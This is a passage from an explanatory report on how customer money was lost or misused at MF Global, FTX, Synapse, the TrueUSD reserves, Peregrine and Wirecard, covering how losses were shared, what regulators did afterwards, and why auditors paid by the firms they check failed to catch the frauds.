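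If the broker goes bankrupt and the pool is too small, customers share it in proportion to their claims, ahead of the firm's other creditors. Under the rules in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, only the cost of administering the pool is paid first. Customers don't have to trace their deposits, and it doesn't matter whose money the firm spent. Even someone whose gold bar is still in the vault has to share the loss. If 20% of the pool is missing and the bar is worth $100,000, its owner must pay in $20,000 to get it back. Customers have an ordinary claim against the firm for whatever the pool can't pay.

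Suppose a broker should be holding $1 million for its customers, but the account contains only $800,000. Each customer gets 80% of what they are owed from that account. The broker has $500,000 of its own left and owes other creditors $1.8 million. The customers' unpaid $200,000 is added to those creditors' claims, making $2 million of claims on $500,000, so customers and other creditors get 25 cents for each dollar still owed to them.

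| Customer | Claim | From the pool | From the broker's own assets | Total | Total without segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $500,000 | $400,000 | $25,000 | $425,000 | $232,000 |
| Ben | $300,000 | $240,000 | $15,000 | $255,000 | $139,000 |
| Clara | $200,000 | $160,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $93,000 |

The last column assumes that customers and other creditors share the whole $1.3 million equally. Customers would then recover about 46% instead of 85%, so segregation protects them substantially even when the firm has partly broken it.

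Equal sharing begins only when the firm goes bankrupt. If Anna hears a rumour the day before and withdraws her $500,000, only $300,000 is left for Ben and Clara, who get back 60% of their money instead of 80%. Customers who suspect a shortfall therefore have good reason to withdraw at once, and each withdrawal reduces the share the rest get back. The method also depends on a reliable list of what each customer is owed, which MF Global had.

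### MF Global's last week

MF Global's chief executive, Jon Corzine, had run Goldman Sachs and been governor of New Jersey. When he arrived in March 2010, the firm still made most of its money by handling customers' trades, and he wanted to turn it into an investment bank. His largest bet was on European government bonds. MF Global bought them with loans that were secured by the bonds and lasted until the bonds matured, and it recorded a profit immediately. The trades went through the clearing house LCH, which demanded more margin as the European debt crisis worsened.

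James Giddens, the lawyer a court appointed as trustee to wind up MF Global, found that the firm's bond positions had peaked at nearly $7 billion, more than four and a half times its equity, while its treasury department still tracked cash partly by word of mouth (*James W. Giddens, Trustee for the Liquidation of MF Global Inc., Submits*, 2012).

*Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* gives the most detailed account of what followed. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), filed it against the firm, Corzine and the assistant treasurer, Edith O'Brien. Much of it rests on recorded telephone calls. The complaint contains allegations, but court orders later confirmed the central one, that MF Global unlawfully used nearly $1 billion of customers' money.

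The amount a broker owes its customers changes throughout the day, so brokers normally keep some of their own money in the customer accounts as a cushion, which they are free to withdraw. Transfers from customer accounts to the firm's own accounts were therefore routine at MF Global, and they were legal as long as the cushion covered them. The law required the accounts to hold enough to cover what customers were owed at every moment, but the firm had to calculate the balance only once a day, as of the close of business, and had until noon the next day to finish. Its treasury staff therefore made transfers during the day without knowing how large the cushion was.

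A weaker rule covered customers who traded on foreign exchanges. Under what regulators called the "alternative method", a broker could hold less for these customers than it owed them and use the difference itself. MF Global's finance chief thought this too risky and limited the firm's use of these customers' money to the amount of its own spare cash in the other customer accounts. If the firm had $400 million of spare cash there and $200 million in the foreign accounts, taking $700 million from the foreign accounts would use $500 million of customers' money, which is $100 million over the limit. According to the CFTC, MF Global exceeded its own limit on at least five business days that October.

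On 6 October 2011, MF Global's treasurer said on a recorded line that the firm was "skating on the edge". Jon Corzine, the chief executive, who nicknamed the treasurer "the Gravedigger", was reluctant to draw on the firm's $1.2 billion bank credit line, partly because doing so would make the firm look short of money.

Moody's downgraded MF Global on Monday 24 October, and the next day the firm announced a quarterly loss of more than $191 million. Customers withdrew money, and trading partners and clearing houses asked for more collateral. On Wednesday the firm moved to draw the last $303 million of its credit line. It began that day with a cushion of almost $300 million in its US customer accounts, but O'Brien and her staff moved more than $500 million out. A bank moved $325 million back that evening, but the accounts were still $298 million short.

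The next day's report to the regulators nevertheless showed a surplus of $116 million, because staff had not properly recorded $415 million of transfers. On Thursday the treasury took out at least $525 million more. When Bank of New York Mellon asked whether one of the transfers was legal, O'Brien wrongly replied that the money did not have to be segregated during the day.

On Friday, JPMorgan refused to help MF Global sell assets until MF Global covered its British affiliate's overdrafts. O'Brien moved $200 million from a customer account to one of the firm's own, then sent $175 million of it to the affiliate. JPMorgan noticed where the money had come from and asked for a signed letter saying the transfers were legal, but nobody at MF Global signed one. MF Global staff also added $540 million to Thursday's reported customer balance without supporting documents.

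| Close of business | MF Global's report to regulators | Actual position of the US customer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 26 October | $116 million surplus | $298 million deficit |
| Thursday 27 October | Surplus of over $200 million | $413 million deficit |
| Friday 28 October | None by Sunday afternoon | About $900 million deficit |

By Sunday, an internal draft showed a $952 million deficit, and staff were still looking for an adjustment that would eliminate it. The shortfall ended talks with Interactive Brokers, the last potential buyer, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy on Monday.

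Nobody seems to have planned to steal. O'Brien repeatedly tried to get the money back, and each transfer could be seen as a loan that the firm would repay by evening. If MF Global had found a buyer a few days earlier, it could have repaid the money and its customers might never have known. Like the Caisse in Paris, MF Global had sensible controls until it faced a loss it could not afford. Giddens found that the firm's own analysis had underestimated the cash it would need in a crisis by $600 million to $1 billion, roughly the amount it took from customers.

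The European countries later repaid the bonds, as Corzine had expected, but MF Global did not have the cash to hold them until then. Giddens concluded that the firm had used customers' money to help meet margin calls on the bonds. As a clearing house, LCH was right to demand more collateral, but some of the cash that protected it came from the accounts of American farmers and ranchers.

### Repaying MF Global's customers

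A U.S. House (2012) staff report gave the final figure for the missing money as $1.6 billion, up from about $700 million in early reports. About $900 million was missing from US accounts. The other $700 million or so belonged to customers who traded on foreign exchanges. Much of it was in Britain, where the administrators of MF Global's affiliate disputed whether English law treated it as customers' money. Customers protected by US segregation rules could therefore still lose access to their money because it was held in Britain.

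In *Testimony of James W. Giddens* (2012), Giddens told the Senate that within days of the bankruptcy he had moved 10,000 accounts, with three million open positions and $1.5 billion of collateral, to other brokers. He said most customers who traded in the United States had 72% of their property back by January 2012. This had risen to 89% by June 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The MF Global Bankruptcy, Missing Customer Funds, and Proposals for Reform*. The final payment began on 4 April 2014, 29 months after the bankruptcy, and brought customers to 100%. The firm's general assets covered the remaining gap, The Hagstrom Report's *CFTC* (2014) noted, so less was left for its other creditors.

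MF Global's customers had received $6.9 billion by the time its liquidation ended, according to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which oversees the liquidation of failed US brokers (*Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends*, 2016). SIPC's president said the law "works and works well", which is fair as a judgment of the final result. But customers got all their money back only because the firm had enough other assets, and a farmer who needs cash for seed in spring can't use money that arrives two years later. Customers who withdrew their money in time avoided the wait, and the trustee saw no sound basis for pursuing the ordinary customers among them.

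Futures customers had no protection fund, so Giddens proposed one. More than two thirds of those who filed claims had accounts that together made up only 3% of the money MF Global should have segregated, or at most $200 million. A fairly small fund could therefore have repaid most customers within days. Congress did not create one, but regulators abolished the alternative method in 2013 and now require a senior officer to approve any withdrawal of more than a quarter of the cushion in one day. That rule would have shown who approved the transfers at MF Global, though it's less clear that it would have stopped them.

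No one faced criminal charges. Corzine always denied ordering anyone to misuse customers' money, but he agreed to pay $5 million and to stay out of the futures brokerage business for life. O'Brien had to pay $500,000, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in New York Orders Jon S. Corzine to Pay* (2017).

### FTX's exception for its sister company

FTX let customers around the world trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives, often with borrowed money. It acted as exchange, clearing house and custodian. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of the exchange's largest customers.

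An ordinary customer who borrowed on FTX had to keep enough collateral. The exchange's software checked the collateral continually and, if it ran low, automatically sold the customer's positions, at any hour. Bankman-Fried promoted this as safer than clearing through brokers with daily margin calls. In 2022, FTX asked the CFTC for permission to clear leveraged derivatives for the American public in the same way.

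At Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in 2023, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that in July 2019 the company had added a setting to its code, "allow_negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero. On the day of the change, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". FTX also exempted Alameda from automatic sales and gave it a credit line that eventually reached $65 billion, far more than the exchange was worth. Since the exchange had few other assets, any money Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance came from other customers.

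FTX had trouble opening a bank account in its early years, so it told customers to wire dollars directly to accounts that Alameda controlled. One belonged to North Dimension, an Alameda company whose website offered electronics for sale. If a customer sent $10,000, the FTX app showed a balance of $10,000 and an internal entry recorded that Alameda owed FTX the same amount. Alameda could then spend the dollars on trading, start-ups or property without changing the balance the customer saw. Alameda's debt to FTX from these deposits grew to about $8 billion.

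When cryptocurrency prices fell in the spring of 2022, lenders asked Alameda to repay billions of dollars. Caroline Ellison, who ran the firm, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to use FTX customers' money. She also said she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for one worried lender and sent one that hid the debt to FTX. That November, a balance sheet leaked and the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's own token, which set off a run on FTX. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

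Financial stress contributed to FTX's failure too, but the decisive step came three years earlier, when FTX was not short of money and removed the limit for one customer, Alameda. MF Global's staff knew at the time that they were breaking a limit, and some were frightened by it. At FTX, removing the limit meant there was no warning for staff to act on. Better cash forecasts or a larger cushion might have protected the money of MF Global's customers, but they would have done little for FTX's customers, because Alameda could have drawn on the cushion as well. Nor could customers rely on the published size of FTX's insurance fund, the equivalent of a default fund. Wang testified that the software used a random number to help produce the figure.

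Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that he had acted in good faith and believed Alameda was allowed to borrow as other customers did. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### What FTX repaid

FTX's new managers at first expected to repay only part of what customers were owed. They then found more assets, and prices recovered. They also sold the company's stake in the AI developer Anthropic for more than $880 million (Fortune, 2025). By spring 2024, they expected to have up to $16.3 billion for customers and other non-government creditors, who were owed about $11 billion.

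FTX had paid small claims 120% of their value, customers of its American exchange 100% and larger customers of its international exchange 96% by the end of the fourth round of payments in spring 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *After Returning Billions Last Year, FTX Starts Another Creditor Payout Round*. The amount above 100% is interest. The crypto news service AskFuzz (2026) reported that a fifth round of about $900 million began on 31 July and took the total to nearly $10 billion. The American and Bahamian estates pooled their assets so that customers of the international exchange would recover the same share whichever estate they claimed from.

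These percentages are based on prices on 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for $16,871, and a 120% payment on it would be $20,245. When FTX began paying small claims in February 2025, a bitcoin cost around $95,000, so that payment would have bought about a fifth of a bitcoin.

American bankruptcy law values claims as of the date of filing, and there is a practical case for it. John Ray, who took over from Bankman-Fried, said that FTX's international exchange had held only 0.1% of the bitcoin its customers thought they owned, so it could not simply return the coins. Using one date also treats customers who held dollars the same as those who held bitcoin. But FTX's terms of service said that coins in an account remained the customer's property. If FTX had kept to those terms, it would still have had the coins, and customers would have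 gained from the later rise in price.

Bankman-Fried's supporters have cited the repayments as evidence that FTX was never insolvent. Judge Lewis Kaplan had already compared this kind of argument to breaking into the Federal Reserve, spending the loot on lottery tickets and winning. The comparison is good because customers who had asked FTX to store their coins safely carried the risk of Alameda's investments for years and did not get the profits.

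### Synapse and the ledger nobody could check

Synapse held no deposits itself. Since 2014 it had opened accounts at several banks for about 100 financial apps and their users, according to McWilliams (2024), a report by its bankruptcy trustee. Someone who put $1,000 into the savings app Yotta, for example, saw a statement that a bank held the money. The bank had one large pooled account "for the benefit of" many users, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much each user owned and at which bank. From 2020 Synapse also ran a cash management programme through a brokerage subsidiary, and money moved between the banks.

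Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May it cut off its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, from its systems. Evolve could no longer check who was entitled to what, so it froze the accounts. Banking Dive reported that about 85,000 Yotta customers alone lost access to their money. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the US deposit insurer, as trustee. She found that users were owed $265 million while the banks held about $180 million.

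Her figures changed as the banks worked through their records. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* gave her later estimates, which were that the banks had held $219 million in pooled accounts in May 2024 and that the shortfall was between $65 million and $96 million. If both estimates are right, 23% to 30% of the money recorded in the ledger was missing. The Synapse Trustee (2024) knew of no shortfall in the ordinary deposit accounts that Synapse had opened outside the pools.

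The loss is harder to share if the customers' money is spread over two banks. Suppose the ledger places Anna's $500,000 at the first bank and Ben and Clara's combined $500,000 at the second. The first bank has all of Anna's money, but the second has only $300,000. If each bank repays its own customers, Anna gets everything and Ben and Clara get 60%. If the banks pool their money, everyone gets 80%. The second bank may also say that Synapse moved Ben's money to the first bank last year without updating the ledger. If so, the second bank owes Ben nothing. Any of these answers could be right, depending on which record is accurate.

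The banks could not agree on a common solution, and each mostly repaid customers according to its own records. Evolve said Synapse had moved most users' money to other banks before the bankruptcy, while Synapse's founder blamed Evolve. The repayments looked arbitrary to users. One Yotta customer with more than $94,000 told CNBC that Evolve had offered him $128.68.

The apps had advertised deposit insurance, but it did not cover the losses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays when a bank fails, but Synapse was not a bank, and all the banks were still open after it failed.

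On 18 June 2024, the company that hosted Synapse's databases gave notice that it would end its service on 30 June because of unpaid bills, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee Fights to Retain Crucial Data*. The databases held the only record of who owned the money, and McWilliams's team had to hurry to preserve it.

By January 2025 users had received more than $192 million of the $219 million, but the Synapse Trustee (2025) reported that many still had less than the ledger showed they were owed. The shortfall apparently existed before the bankruptcy. McWilliams had no budget to find out its cause or exact size, and eventually asked the court to convert the case to a liquidation or dismiss it, as PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reported. Synapse had almost no money, whereas MF Global still had billions of dollars after it failed. That money paid for Giddens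 to hire forensic accountants, and his office traced substantially all of the $105 billion that moved in and out of the firm in its last week.

Synapse is in some ways the most troubling of the three cases, even though the sums were the smallest, because it could not add up what it owed, as MF Global and FTX could. The gap between Synapse's ledger and the bank balances could have come from misuse of money or from a long series of bookkeeping errors, and outsiders could not tell which. A bank that had compared its balance with the ledger every evening would have noticed a difference while it was still small enough to trace.

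### Record-keeping rules after Synapse

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), a rule covering pooled accounts from which users can make payments. According to RegAlert's *FDIC Extends Comment Period for Proposed Rule on Custodial Deposit Accounts* (2024), a bank would have to keep records of each owner and balance and reconcile them daily. An outside company could still maintain the ledger, but the bank would need direct and continuous access to it, even if that company went bankrupt.

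Such a rule would probably have let Evolve keep paying its customers in May 2024. It would not have settled every dispute, because two banks can each keep orderly records and still disagree about which of them holds a user's money. The FDIC took comments until 16 January 2025, and two years after the proposal there was still no sign of a final rule.

Regulators have otherwise acted case by case. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve how it managed its partnerships with apps. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reached a settlement with Synapse's estate that included a symbolic one-dollar penalty, which allows the bureau to compensate victims from a fund of fines paid by other companies. Lineage Bank, another Synapse partner, accepted an order from the FDIC in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent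 Order* (2026).

*How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto* (Williams, 2026) reported in June that a congressional housing bill about to become law contained a provision on custodial deposits, and that financial technology companies might benefit most from it.

### The TrueUSD reserves

A dispute in Dubai concerns customer money that passed through even more intermediaries. TrueUSD is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one US dollar at any time. Its owner, Techteryx, had placed the reserves backing that promise with two trust companies in Hong Kong, Legacy Trust and First Digital Trust. They transferred $456 million to Aria Commodities, a trading company in Dubai. The money became tied up in trade finance, which can't be turned into cash quickly, and in 2023 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun had to provide emergency funding to keep TrueUSD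 redeemable.

Techteryx says the $456 million was always its property and went to the wrong company. In *Reasons for the Order of H.E. Justice Michael Black KC* (Black, 2025), Justice Black of Dubai's Digital Economy Court explained why he had frozen that sum on 28 February 2025, initially without hearing the other side. He kept the freeze in place after a full hearing, in a judgment he amended that October. The Cryptonomist (2025) reported that he found a serious issue to be tried and a real risk that Aria's side would move or restructure the assets, and that he noted Aria had given no evidence of who owned what it had bought with the money. These findings justify the freeze but do not decide whether Techteryx's claim is correct.

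Both companies on the other end of the transfers deny fault. First Digital Trust says it only carried out instructions to invest in a fund run by the Aria group, according to Today On Chain, and it welcomed the freeze. Matthew Brittain, who speaks for Aria, blames the terms of the investment and says his group never described the fund as liquid or suitable for a stablecoin's reserves. Even if that is true, somebody chose to put money that token holders could demand at any time into a fund that could not return it at short notice.

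In September 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused TrueUSD's former operators of telling the public that dollars fully backed the token when most of the reserves were in a speculative offshore fund. The operators settled without admitting or denying the accusations. Like Yotta's customers, token holders could see their balances and read what they had been promised, but they could not inspect the underlying account. Hong Kong's courts have yet to decide who owns the $456 million.

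## Wirecard, Peregrine and auditors who did not check

Like the holders of TrueUSD, the shareholders, lenders and customers of most companies cannot check the company's bank accounts themselves, so they rely on an auditor. If a company says a bank or trustee holds its money, the auditor is supposed to ask that bank or trustee to confirm it. This simple check failed for years at the American futures broker Peregrine Financial and the German payments company Wirecard.

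### Asking whoever holds the money

In a third-party confirmation, the company signs a form that allows its bank to answer the auditor, and should have no other part in the exchange. The auditor finds the bank's address independently, sends the request and receives the reply directly. ISA 505, the international auditing standard on confirmations, requires the auditor to keep control of the requests and to look for more evidence if a reply seems unreliable.

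A forger needs only one gap in these precautions. If the auditor copies the bank's address from a statement the company supplied, the forger can print his own address on it. If the reply passes through the company, someone there can change it. In either case, the reply is no more reliable than the company's own word, though it looks like independent evidence in the auditor's files. When a trustee keeps the money at a bank, the auditor should ask both the trustee and the bank, because the trustee may have spent the money or never received it.

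### Peregrine's post office box

Peregrine, based in Cedar Falls, Iowa, had to segregate its customers' money under the same rules as MF Global. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole from customers for about twenty years. He described his method in a signed confession, which police found in July 2012 after he attempted suicide.

Wasendorf made sure nobody else at the firm saw the real bank statements, and produced false ones with a scanner, Photoshop and office printers. When auditors and supervisors began mailing confirmation forms to banks, he rented a post office box and listed it on the false statements as the bank's address. When the forms arrived there, he filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back. By 2012 Peregrine was reporting more than $200 million in an account at U.S. Bank that held about $5 million.

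Peregrine's outside auditor was an accountant who worked alone from her home near Chicago. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, also examined the firm and was deceived in the same way. Reuters reported in 2012 that the NFA had received a reply from the real bank in 2011 showing only about $7 million. Soon afterward the NFA received a fax with the much larger figure it expected, and accepted it.

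In 2012 the NFA moved to an electronic service that sent requests to bank staff whose identity it had already checked. Wasendorf could not intercept these. He signed the form authorising the bank to reply and attempted suicide shortly afterwards, and the NFA learned the true balance within a day or so. A judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison in January 2013. He could have been caught earlier, without better accountants or a larger budget, if the requests had gone to an address he did not control.

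### Wirecard's escrow accounts

Wirecard processed card payments and owned a bank. In 2018 it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. It said that partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled payments for it where it had no licence, mainly in Asia. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The partners supposedly left the earnings in escrow accounts managed by a trustee.

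The Bundestag's *Zur Rolle der Wirtschaftsprüfer im Wirecard-Skandal* recorded that EY, one of the four firms that audit most of the world's large companies, approved Wirecard's accounts without qualification for every year from 2009 to 2018. The escrow accounts dated from 2015, so several of those audits covered them. The first trustee was Citadelle, a small firm in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

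A letter from a trustee counts as outside evidence, so EY's mistake was less crude than mailing a form to a forger's post office box. But a trustee can lie, and a Singapore court later convicted Citadelle's director over false letters about the accounts. The obvious way to check the trustee's word was to ask the bank. Martin Wambach, an auditor whom the German parliament appointed as special investigator, examined EY's files with a team from the firm Rödl & Partner. A person familiar with the findings said EY's evidence came largely from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks (Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*).

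EY also had warnings. In 2016 the trustee accidentally revealed to EY that he held no money for Wirecard, when the accounts showed him holding about €150 million (The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016*, 2023). Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found a Citadelle balance confirmation for 2016 with visibly manipulated signatures. A Bundestag committee asked its investigators whether EY had received a version in which the manipulation was detectable.

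The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, recounts that on 16 March 2017 EY told Wirecard it lacked adequate proof of some of the revenue booked in 2015 and 2016, and that this might lead it to qualify its opinion. EY repeated the warning on 29 March but gave the 2016 accounts a clean opinion on 5 April. Wirecard had also hired EY in September 2016 to investigate claims about an inflated acquisition in India. That investigation ended unfinished in 2018 at the urging of Wirecard's management board. The parliamentary inquiry could not understand how EY had been able to approve the 2016 accounts.

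Wirecard collapsed after a special audit by another firm, KPMG, which its supervisory board hired in October 2019 under pressure from investors. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the escrow money or the partner business's revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. By then Wirecard claimed to have moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. EY asked for a test transfer of €440 million, which never arrived, and then the banks told EY that the documents were false. On 18 June Wirecard disclosed that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. It filed for insolvency a week later.

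### The regulator and the critics

Outsiders had been raising doubts for five years. *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the AfD party's dissent from the parliamentary inquiry, notes that the Financial Times began a series called "House of Wirecard" in April 2015. In February 2016 short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, published an anonymous report under the name Zatarra that accused Wirecard of money laundering. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported on suspected forged contracts in Wirecard's Singapore office, and that October it published internal documents suggesting that many of the customers listed for Wirecard's partners did not exist.

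The German financial regulator, BaFin, treated the critics as the more urgent problem. On 18 February 2019 it banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months, its first such ban for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

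BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, since short sellers have a motive to spread false stories, but investigating the critics did not prevent anyone from examining the company. Under the German system of the time, a small private panel examined company accounts first, and BaFin could take over only if that failed. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019, and the panel had not finished when the company collapsed sixteen months later. According to BTW Media, the European markets authority found deficiencies in how the system selected risky companies and set the scope of its examinations.

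A Bundestag paper cites a report in the Berliner Zeitung that on 13 February 2019, five days before the short-selling ban, EY alerted the audit watchdog, APAS, to suspected irregularities at Wirecard. If the report is correct, investors saw a regulator defending the company while its auditor was privately reporting concerns about it. That spring, EY gave Wirecard's 2018 accounts another clean opinion.

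The parliamentary inquiry blamed EY and the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, for oversight failures (Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse*, 2021). By then, Germany had passed a law that abolished the panel and gave BaFin the power to investigate accounts itself.

### Sanctions, the Munich trial and the civil claims

In April 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 for breaching its duties in its 2016 to 2018 Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from new audits of companies "of public interest", which include listed companies and banks. EY could keep its existing clients and renew their contracts (Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*). APAS also fined five current and former EY auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and closed seven other cases after the auditors gave up their licences (Compliance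 Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*).

The exemption resembles the way Chrome went on accepting Entrust's older certificates. A full ban would have forced EY's German clients to find new auditors at once, and a large company has only three other firms of similar size to choose from, some of which may already be advising it. Some companies were stricter than APAS and decided against using EY, including Commerzbank, the development bank KfW and the fund manager DWS.

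APAS made no formal finding on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The distinction matters for the civil claims because, under the law that applied to these audits, a merely negligent auditor of a listed company owed its client at most €4 million per audit. The insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, is suing EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Wirecard lawsuit against EY claims 1.5 billion euros in damages* (2023). He will have to show something worse than negligence to get most of it.

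Jaffé won a preliminary point in December 2025, when the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that EY must tell him what its files on the 2016 to 2019 audits contain, let him inspect them, and answer his questions about the 2016 audit. The court rejected his demand for the 2014 and 2015 files.

Wirecard's shareholders claim about €8.5 billion from its estate and other creditors about €7 billion, but the estate had roughly €650 million in late 2025, according to Deloitte Legal. In November 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, ruled that shareholders' claims rank below those of ordinary creditors. On these figures, before the costs of the proceedings, ordinary creditors would get about 9 cents per euro instead of 4, and shareholders would get nothing. In September 2024, a Munich court ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages (Baker McKenzie's *Germany Wirecard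 board members liable for EUR 140 million*, 2025), but few expect to collect much from them.

That leaves EY as the only solvent target. In BayObLG (2025), Bavaria's highest civil court kept claims against EY out of the investors' model case, a procedure that decides questions common to thousands of suits. It reasoned that the procedure covers false information given to the market, and that Wirecard, not EY, had published the accounts. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld this in 2026, rejecting complaints from the model plaintiff and more than a thousand others (*Wirecard-Skandal*, Knauth, 2026). Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor. A related ruling should speed up such suits, because it found that a court had been wrong to suspend a bank's claim against EY because of the model case (Glade Michel Wirtz's *Anwendungsbereich KapMuG*, 2026).

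The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers has been running since December 2022. On 3 December 2026, the 298th day of hearings, the presiding judge discussed scheduling the prosecutors' closing speech for 10 December and the verdict for 14 January 2027, though these dates could slip again (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*). Braun, in custody since July 2020, says that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. The judges said in September that they had found no sign that the business existed (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*). Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai office, has largely confirmed the charges, while the former chief accountant denies taking part. Jan Marsalek, the board member Braun blames, has been in hiding since 2020.

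### When the audited company pays

Wirecard chose and paid its auditor, as nearly all companies do. The people who rely on an audit opinion are mostly outsiders, such as lenders and investors, who have no contract with the auditor and can't dismiss it. Capture commonly happens this way. Even an honest auditor may accept an explanation it would have questioned if losing the client had mattered less.

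Suppose a client brings an audit firm €1 million in profit a year, would stay for another eight years, and would leave if it received a qualified opinion. Insisting on better evidence could then cost the firm €8 million. If the firm signs without that evidence, there is a 10% chance that a fraud comes to light and it has to pay €4 million in damages, an expected cost of €400,000. The exposed fraud would have to cost the firm a further €76 million through damage to its reputation before insisting became the better choice. A firm of EY's size could well lose that much, but the career of the partner who decides may depend on one client.

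It is hard to measure how much this matters, because outsiders seldom know what an honest audit would have found. Pollution is an exception, because someone else can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) used such repeat measurements in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and the fee was often too low to cover careful work.

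The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which were randomly assigned to a new system. The others continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the regulator's new system, each plant's auditor was chosen by lot and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could neither pick an agreeable auditor nor withhold payment. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

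Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, but few of the true readings were. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the results do not just reflect a few honest auditors.

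The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### How far the Gujarat result applies

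Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, the central pool and repeat measurements together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also lasted only two years, and plants and auditors might have found new ways to collude given more time.

The larger difficulty is that most company accounts are harder to check than chimney emissions. An engineer can repeat an emissions reading in a day, but the value of a bank's loans or of an unfinished factory depends on judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree. An auditor also needs a year or two to understand a multinational company, so drawing a new one by lot every year would often replace auditors before they understood the business. A bank balance is the part of the accounts most like an emissions reading, because it has a single right answer that a second person can easily check. The Gujarat evidence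 is therefore probably a good guide to checking bank balances, but a less certain one to other work in which the examined party pays, such as credit ratings or some outside testing of AI systems.

The fact that firms pay their own auditors does not fully explain these two frauds. The NFA accepted Wasendorf's forgeries even though he had not chosen it and could not dismiss it. Wirecard paid KPMG, but KPMG still reported that it could not verify the money. KPMG had to answer a narrow question in public, while the NFA was conducting a routine examination of a firm it had no particular reason to suspect.

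Auditors' more basic defence is that audits are not designed to uncover collusive forgery. Auditing standards require "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and let auditors treat documents as genuine unless there is reason to doubt them. Samples and routine checks work well against errors and a single dishonest employee, but badly when managers, business partners and a trustee all support the same lie. PYMNTS reported that EY attributed the missing money to a sophisticated global fraud. After the APAS decision, EY said it regretted that the "collusive fraud" had gone undetected (The Millennial Source's *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY*, 2023).

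The defence is fair for many audits, because treating every client as a suspect would cost far more than it is worth for most companies. It is less convincing for Wirecard, because EY had reason for doubt. EY had told the company in writing that it lacked proof of revenue, and the trustee had once denied holding the money. EY could have written to the bank directly, and even a perfect forgery from Citadelle would not have changed the bank's reply.

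After Peregrine, American regulators required banks holding futures customers' money to give supervisors direct access to the balances, so that checking them was not left to auditors. The NFA now compares the balances with the brokers' own reports every day.

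## Outages at CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft

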